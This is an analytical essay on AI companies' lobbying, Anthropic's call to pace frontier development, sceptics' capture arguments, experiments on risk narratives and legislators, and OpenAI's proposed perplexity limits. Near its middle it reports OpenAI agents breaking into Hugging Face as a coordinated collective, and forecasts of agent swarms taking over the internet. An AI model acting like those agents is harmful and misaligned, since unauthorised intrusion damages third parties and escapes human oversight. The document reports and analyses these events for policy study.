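Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million for the same years. Both companies' spending grew more than tenfold in two years but remained well below Meta's, which was about $26 million in 2025 and covered other issues besides AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the consumer group Public Citizen. According to the report's title, one in four federal lobbyists works on AI.

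Senior European Commission officials publish records of their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI with outside groups in 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. The group also found that the digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

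These figures measure access, not influence, and they combine companies that want opposite things. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, has raised more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour safety rules. Legislators lobbied by both sides may hear about more risks than those nobody lobbies, but they probably hear about few risks that neither side cares about.

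### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to advance much faster that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

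He proposed three steps:

- Every leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
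- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify it.

Amodei also said he had not supported the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers at that point, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

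Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. The article pointed out that nobody had named a model that pacing would delay. However, OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

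The White House was unmoved. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and should stay there, and blamed "negative forces" for stirring up fears, according to a Washington Post account relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI carried risks but found it odd that companies were begging for regulation. "It feels a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse," he said in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), but he did not say what hidden aim he suspected. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*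 (2026). Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign.

One answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, and competition law may bar it from agreeing with that rival to slow down together. But this doesn't explain why a company that expects disaster within a year can't postpone a single product.

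The industry's most prominent joint warning failed to persuade the officials with the most power to act on it, which counts against the idea that officials adopt whatever future developers describe. The two sides disagreed about the danger, but both assumed that the United States was in a race with China, which developers had been talking about for years. Vance cited the race to defend his caution, Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and Heck's list of requests included a ban on selling advanced chips to China.

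In October the White House and several developers agreed on the voluntary Joint Commitment. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed, because the break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and the approaching election had all put pressure on officials during the same few weeks.

### How OpenAI's position moved

OpenAI's record helps show whether companies lead policy or follow it. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license AI developers. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) write in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that he echoed President Biden's order on AI and later "fell in line" with Trump's.

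| Date | OpenAI | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Asks for an agency to license developers | No binding rules for AI models |
| October 2023 | | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests, without requiring licences |
| August 2024 | Opposes California's SB 1047 and says such rules should be federal | |
| January 2025 | | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs one to remove "barriers" to American leadership |
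| March 2025 | Asks the White House to shield developers from state laws | |
| May 2025 | Altman opposes approval before release | |
| December 2025 | | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| September 2026 | Altman supports pacing | Trump rejects it |

The request for licences came before any federal policy, and the government never granted it. Altman reversed his position after Trump had taken office and changed the government's direction, which supports the view that the company followed the government. But OpenAI had already opposed a demanding state bill five months before the inauguration. In 2022 it had also argued to EU officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk, so in private it favoured regulation less than Altman's testimony suggested.

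OpenAI did, however, ask for protection from state laws nine months before Trump acted on them, though investors and other technology companies wanted the same thing. The dates are consistent with OpenAI adjusting its public vision to suit each administration while steadily pressing for federal rules. If so, that vision is unlikely to have determined the administration's ideas.

### Why sceptics distrust the warnings

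Sceptics accuse the companies of having one of three motives. The simplest is advertising, since warning that a machine could end civilisation also implies that it is capable enough for routine business tasks. Quartz interpreted an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

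*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) relays another accusation, made by the technology industry critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, that talk of superintelligence distracts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds strained electricity grids, water use, exploited workers and surveillance to the list of neglected harms. It also argues that presenting AI as an unprecedented threat gives industry insiders more authority than the public. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in experiments and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. Officials with limited time might still behave differently from survey respondents.

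Vance hinted that companies want rules to shut out rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei had made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more consolidated and less transparent. Noah, writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

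Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes the most careful version of this case because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He objects that every proposal happens to suit Anthropic, which would have the government require its competitors to run the tests it already runs. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, as Amodei says, but they have legal authority. Karpf expects evaluators without it to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts while earning large fees from the company.

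His point about legal force is strong, but Amodei's essay partly answers it by asking governments to make the access compulsory. The claim that the plan favours Anthropic over its competitors is weaker, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the plan and would hardly have done so if it were designed to hold them back. Musk did have a reason to be friendly, as Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him. But their support doesn't answer Palihapitiya's objection, since all four companies could gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It argues that a central regulator would be just as vulnerable to pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professions that AI threatens.

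Anthropic's conduct after September gives the sceptics some support. Heck had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block models that prove unsafe. The confidential draft that journalists described in October limited that power to three dangers, and only above a high threshold of deaths or damage.

### Decoys

Vertesi and colleagues offer a theory that does not require anyone to be lying. They use "decoy" to mean a debate that looks like a challenge to the AI industry but draws attention away from the people gaining money and power through it. They describe five such debates, about what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. Some decoys are deliberate, while well-meaning critics create others.

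In the safety decoy, companies present extinction as the great danger and themselves as best placed to prevent it. In the regulatory decoy, they ask for rules because they expect to help write them, as American railway owners did when they helped shape laws that protected them from new competitors. Vertesi and colleagues prefer remedies that hardly mention AI: stronger competition law, higher taxes on capital gains and fewer tax loopholes for investors.

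This theory explains how a legislature could add every known harm to its list of risks and still leave the ownership of data centres untouched, which a study of risk lists can miss. But the theory is almost impossible to disprove. Vertesi and colleagues say that even attention to biased algorithms and to suicides involving chatbots advances the industry's project, although they call both harms reprehensible. If warnings about extinction and complaints about discrimination both serve the companies, a regulator's choice of topic can't count as evidence against the theory. The theory also assumes that the concentration of power matters more than the technical dangers, which the other side disputes.

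### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all three accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company. Other people have given up money to speak out. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions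 of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September, saying the company was "gambling with our lives".

This is good evidence that the fear did not originate in marketing departments. But the experts are less separate from the industry than Alexander implies. Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning in 2023, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Researchers can also share Amodei's fear without supporting his remedy, and the 1,580 were not asked whether evaluators should have desks at Anthropic.

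On the second point, Alexander cites an October 2013 transcript in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an OpenAI employee, he said he worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

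The 2017 interview is the most important evidence. In it, Amodei described the same problem and much the same solution nine years before Anthropic planned to sell shares, so it is very unlikely that he invented either for the sale. The interview doesn't explain the timing of his proposal, however. He rejected a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and proposed a slowdown in 2026, when by Karpf's account Anthropic was winning. His explanation is that the models are now worth studying. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that people find a slowdown easier to support when they are ahead.

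The claim that the plots would be foolish is strongest against the theory that the warnings are advertising, because the warnings annoyed the president and may help California argue in court that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. But it makes sense for companies to seek rules that keep out competitors, as the railway owners found.

Accusations of capture can also serve commercial interests. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for the tactic of crying "capture" to block regulation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the claim that safety fears are a "psyop", and that the claim had reached the White House. So a regulator who ignores warnings because they come from companies may be following the advice of other companies.

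### Why sincerity settles little

Karpf thinks the insiders believe what they say, but in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) he warns that their belief is no reason for others to agree. Even sincere people can narrow which risks others consider. Amodei's essay mentions loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but his three steps focus mainly on making models safe and verifying that they are. An official who trusted him completely would have a plan for rogue agents but not for biased hiring tools.

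Sincere fear can even lead people to seek power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, asks why people who believe AI could destroy the world within three years keep building it at full speed. The essay responds to another by Alexander, which argues that careful companies should get ahead and then use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate the field, because in both, people reason that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first.

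A self-serving warning can still be true. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from sounding alarmed might issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 27 per cent. An employee who must give up a fortune to issue the warning might do so 30 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't, so that warning should raise the estimate to 60 per cent. The same reasoning explains why Coxon's resignation could reasonably count for more than his former employer's essay, and why the essay still counts for something.

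### How good the forecasts have been

Motives matter less once a forecast has a date, because anyone can check it. Developers' dated forecasts about AI have a mixed record.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: AI may let many more people carry out large biological attacks | 2025–2026 | No known attack; Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger |
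| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code | June–September 2025 | Missed for programmers in general, but AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI that transforms the world could be two years away | Early 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | March–September 2027 | Not yet due |

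Amodei's forecast about code was too early, but it was much closer to the truth than the view that AI would remain a novelty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line. Buterin similarly contrasts 2024, when AI meant chatbots, with 2026, when he says it was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. An official who dismissed developers' forecasts as sales talk in 2024 would have prepared for chatbots rather than for more capable systems.

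That mistake would have had serious consequences because laws take so long to make. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect 23 months later, in January 2026. A legislature that started only after the July 2026 break-in and worked at the same speed would have its first rule in force in June 2028. By then, the years in both of Amodei's forecasts, 2027 and 2028, will have arrived. California's law was already in force at the time of the break-in, though it did not prevent it.

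Amodei made a related complaint in a January essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", although public opinion had shifted from doom to opportunity. Semafor noted that he also warned against "doomerism" in the essay. If officials pay less attention to a risk while it grows, they are following fashion, and a developer who points this out is helping them.

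Believing every forecast would also have been a mistake. A government that planned around Musk's date would have prepared for machines smarter than any human by the end of 2025, perhaps neglecting more routine work. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that industries can demand more proof to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. A sensible official might therefore assume that developers' dates are early by a year or more, but still begin preparing.

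The companies' accurate warnings have been about what models can do, not how society will respond to them. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Payroll records, which governments already collect, will provide some of the best evidence of whether this happens.

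## Experiments on whether stories about AI change attention to risk

Experiments come closer than lobbying records to showing what an official would have worried about if a company had kept quiet, because researchers randomly assign who reads which story. One set of experiments tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. Another tested which messages about AI get a response from state legislators.

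### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

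One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the tone consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants in the February study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were mixing up likelihood and impact in their answers, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group.

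| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
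| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. The adjustment is necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent cut-off by chance.

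The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. In June, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, regardless of which headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which critics would predict. It only just missed the cut-off after adjustment, which is not enough reason to dismiss it. A stronger reason for doubt is that the larger June study did not repeat it. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. Still, the two results differ by more than would usually be expected by chance. Half the people in May were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement about present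 harms, while those in June rated several. Either difference might have affected the results.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that people who discuss distant dangers do not automatically pay less attention to present ones.

### From the public to officials

Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Suppose a person rates their concern about catastrophe at 5 and about present harms at 7, then reads a warning and raises the catastrophe rating to 5.3. Their concern about present harms hasn't changed, but its share of the total has fallen from 58 to 57 per cent. An office that divided its staff in proportion to concern would move a little time away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank risks in the first two studies, which is closer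 to a committee's choice, but they based their main test of distraction on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts that the result counts against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes from evidence outside the laboratory that attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, while people discussed existential risk. That is reassuring, but interest in every aspect of AI grew during those years, so present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings.

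The headlines also differed from a corporate vision. They were short news items, and people answered questions straight after reading them. Longer exposure may have a larger effect.

Warnings of extinction may also do little to make voters press for rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations and take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They point out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. If so, the public's resistance to distraction offers limited protection, because officials may be listening to experts and companies instead of voters.

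### Emails to state legislators

The main experiment on officials took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each also framed AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. All of them invited the recipient to a webinar for legislators, which the researchers held that December.

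Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, although many people assume that technical subjects call for technical evidence.

Engagement here means someone in the office clicked a link to a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. This would include an aide who clicked out of curiosity or a legislator who read the story and dismissed it.

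The percentages are also relative, so the practical importance of the result depends on the base rate, the share of control offices that engaged. Neither the study's abstract nor the researchers' later article gives that figure. If it was 5 per cent and the offices were split equally into three groups of about 2,400, expert information would have raised engagement to 6.4 per cent and stories to 6.7 per cent, or about 34 and 41 extra offices. With a base rate of 20 per cent, the same relative increases would mean about 136 and 165 extra offices.

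Schiff and Schiff's later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives examples of the stories, including one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The ethical framing drew as much engagement as the economic one, among both Democrats and Republicans. This counts against the idea that legislators are interested only in the futures that industry promotes. Williams's arrest is the kind of present harm that talk of the future supposedly crowds out.

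But no office received a story about catastrophe or a message from a developer. The experiment also measured interest in only one message at a time, so it could not show whether an office that clicked on the story about China became more or less interested in wrongful arrests.

Legislative offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both stories and expert information. An early story could therefore matter more than a later one, because legislators have not yet decided which risks belong in a bill. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more.

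*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* found that narrative messages could also undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A click on a story is therefore a poor predictor of whether the reader will support what its author wants.

### Whose concerns reach Congress

One of the two researchers also studied members of Congress. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected their tweets about AI, along with 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames (innovation, ethics and competition with other countries) and then tested whether tweets from the public and from Congress rose in the same week.

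When public tweeting about AI in general rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varied, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about it that week, 22 per cent above their baseline of 6.7. The increase was 20 per cent for innovation, 13 per cent for ethics, which was not statistically significant, and 4 per cent for competition.

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when it discussed AI's economic side, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. The estimates for innovation and ethics are both imprecise, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The study was also not an experiment, so a news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to discuss AI in the same week. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation. In addition, people who use the hashtag "#AI" are not typical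 voters.

In the same data, ethics went from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half of them in three years, overtaking innovation, while its share of the public's tweets grew only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress evidently got this concern from somewhere other than the hashtag. Innovation remained the public's most common theme during this period, so a dominant story about economic promise did not stop members from adding risks to their agenda.

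### Why the messenger matters

Experiments on ordinary lobbying suggest that legislators are harder to persuade than critics of corporate influence fear. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Lobbyists' information did not make legislators significantly more likely to support a bill or budget item in public in any of the four.

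The first experiment is the most informative because it compared two messengers. It covered 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A citizen advocate, a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature, briefed some members in person on four randomly chosen bills. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other members the same kind of briefing, with the same information. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect on whether members co-sponsored the bills. The staff member's briefings raised co-sponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for this group having been assigned more popular bills by chance.

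The staff member's result fits an earlier experiment in the same legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus there and briefing about 75 legislators, again on four of 16 real bills. Camp and colleagues report that those briefings raised co-sponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from nearly 10 per cent.

The other three experiments, in which the researchers sent emails about funding for higher education and counted supportive tweets, are weaker evidence. In the last one, no legislator in either group tweeted, so the test could not show whether the lobbying was useless or tweeting was a task that legislators simply ignore. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building, which suggests the setting can matter as much as the argument.

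A developer's chief executive is more like the advocate than the caucus's staff member. If legislators discount information from interested parties, a company's essay may have little effect under the company's name, and more once a trusted adviser includes its ideas in a briefing. This would make corporate influence harder to find in lobbying records, because the last person to brief the legislator would be a neutral employee. This is conjecture, because Camp and colleagues measured support for already drafted proposals on veterans' benefits and college funding, which legislators already understood. A vision of AI would have its effect earlier, when officials are deciding which dangers a bill should cover.

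### The missing experiment

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Schiff and Schiff gave officials a developer's vision and then recorded which risks they wrote down. An experiment that did so would test much more directly whether such visions narrow the range of risks officials consider.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports only one known earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. An experiment on narrowing would need a sample nearly that large. Suppose officials name five risks on average, with a standard deviation of two. With 150 people split into three groups, researchers could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 1.1 risks or more. With 600 people, they could detect a difference of about 0.6. Researchers could reach 600 by including committee staff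 and agency officials, who do much of the drafting.

Each participant would read one of three texts of equal length:

- a developer's published warning about loss of control and biological weapons
- a developer's published essay about the benefits of AI
- a plain description of how AI models work, with no forecasts

Half of each group would get the text from its original author, and the other half would get the same material in a briefing from the legislature's research staff. Camp and colleagues' results suggest that the source could make a large difference. All the material would be genuine, so nobody would have to deceive officials about a matter they might later vote on.

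Participants would then receive the outline of an AI bill and fill in its blank list of risks. They should not choose from a set of options, because the options would remind them of harms they might have forgotten. Next, they would divide 100 hours of staff time among the risks they had named. Coders who did not know which text each person had read would sort the answers into categories fixed in advance, such as the 24 in the MIT map of AI governance documents. The hours would be the weights in an effective number of risks, calculated the same way as the effective number of futures.

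If the warning narrows officials' attention, those who read it will name fewer risks that it does not mention, such as biased hiring or the loss of privacy, and their effective number of risks will fall. If they instead name as many of these other risks as the group given the plain description, and their effective number stays the same or rises, that would be evidence against narrowing. The researchers would need to state beforehand how small a fall they would treat as no fall. With 200 people in each group, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of about 0.4 risks either way, so it could rule out an average loss of half a risk.

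If the list did shrink, it might be because officials had learned something true. To test this, a fourth group could read the test results behind the warning without the company's account of the future. If that group's lists shrank just as much, the test results rather than the company's account would explain the change.

A finding of no effect would have a different weakness. Many officials, including those in the control group, have been reading developers' forecasts for years, so one more essay might change nothing even if earlier ones had changed a great deal. State legislators first elected in November 2026 would make better subjects, particularly before their first briefing on AI. The researchers could also follow them for a full session and compare the risks they wrote down on the first day with those in the bills they later sponsored.

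## Finding the unstated assumptions in a company's vision

Officials who must respond to a developer's essay next week can look for its unstated assumptions without waiting for an experiment on legislators. This takes some effort because a writer can hide assumptions, as Barkett's four rhetorical moves show. Four older methods help readers list and test these assumptions.

### Assumption-based planning

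Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when much of what the army had planned for was disappearing. James Dewar, one of those researchers, described the method in a 2002 book. The analyst starts with a written plan and works through these steps:

1. List the assumptions. For each action in the plan, ask what the planners must believe for it to make sense. Actions are a better guide than stated beliefs, since people write down only the beliefs they notice.
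2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the plan to change substantially, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail during the plan's lifetime.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show an assumption starting to fail.
4. Plan shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
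5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a town plans a school for 400 pupils because a housebuilder has promised 1,000 new homes. The plan assumes that the homes will be built. That assumption is load-bearing because the school is pointless without the homes, and vulnerable because housebuilders sometimes go bankrupt. A drop in applications for building permits would be a signpost that the homes might not be built. The town could shape events by paying for an access road, and hedge by designing half the school so that it could become offices.

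A regulator can treat a company's vision in the same way, as a plan that public rules might one day depend on.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that developers would agree on these limits and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

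As a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the four tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is 2. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

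OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits eight days earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Davidmanheim (2026), quotes the passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, assuming the usual natural logarithm), but says he doesn't know what they will be.

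The proposal depends on at least six assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity means a more capable model | Models become much stronger without reaching the limit | Developers also improve models after pretraining |
| Scores are comparable between companies | One company reaches the limit before an equally capable rival | Companies divide text into tokens differently |
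| Companies do not worsen their scores on purpose | The limit stops only honest companies | A worse score need not mean a weaker model |
| A few leading developers can set the limits | Other developers pass them | OpenAI expects other models to catch up with today's best |
| Danger rises with capability | Systems below the limit cause harm | Some weak systems already have |
| People can tell when safeguards are sufficient | Companies pass a limit too early, or can never pass it | Nobody has settled what evidence would be enough |

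The second assumption is vulnerable, but the vision probably doesn't depend on it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.69 and 0.53. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly replied to such criticism that an adjustment would be easy.

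The first assumption matters much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released up to late 2025. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model. (OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, and the graph may not correct for this, so the improvement in pretraining could be larger than it looks.)

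Perplexity is also a poor basis for a limit "relative to people". In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, so officials can't use a perplexity score to judge how far ahead of people a model is at anything they care about.

It is also unclear who would set and enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree on them, but also write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In another post, OpenAI predicts that risky capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories" and that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If so, an agreement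 among the leading developers can delay the spread of those capabilities but can't prevent it.

The assumption that more capable models are more dangerous holds for some risks but not others. A model that can't plan or write working code is unlikely to escape its developer's control, so the assumption is reasonable for that risk. It fails for nudification apps, which harmed schoolgirls in Almendralejo in 2023 despite being far less capable than today's best models. OpenAI offered its proposal as a way to manage superintelligence, not as a general AI policy, so leaving out such harms isn't a flaw. The omission would become a flaw if a legislature adopted the limit and assumed that AI needed no further regulation.

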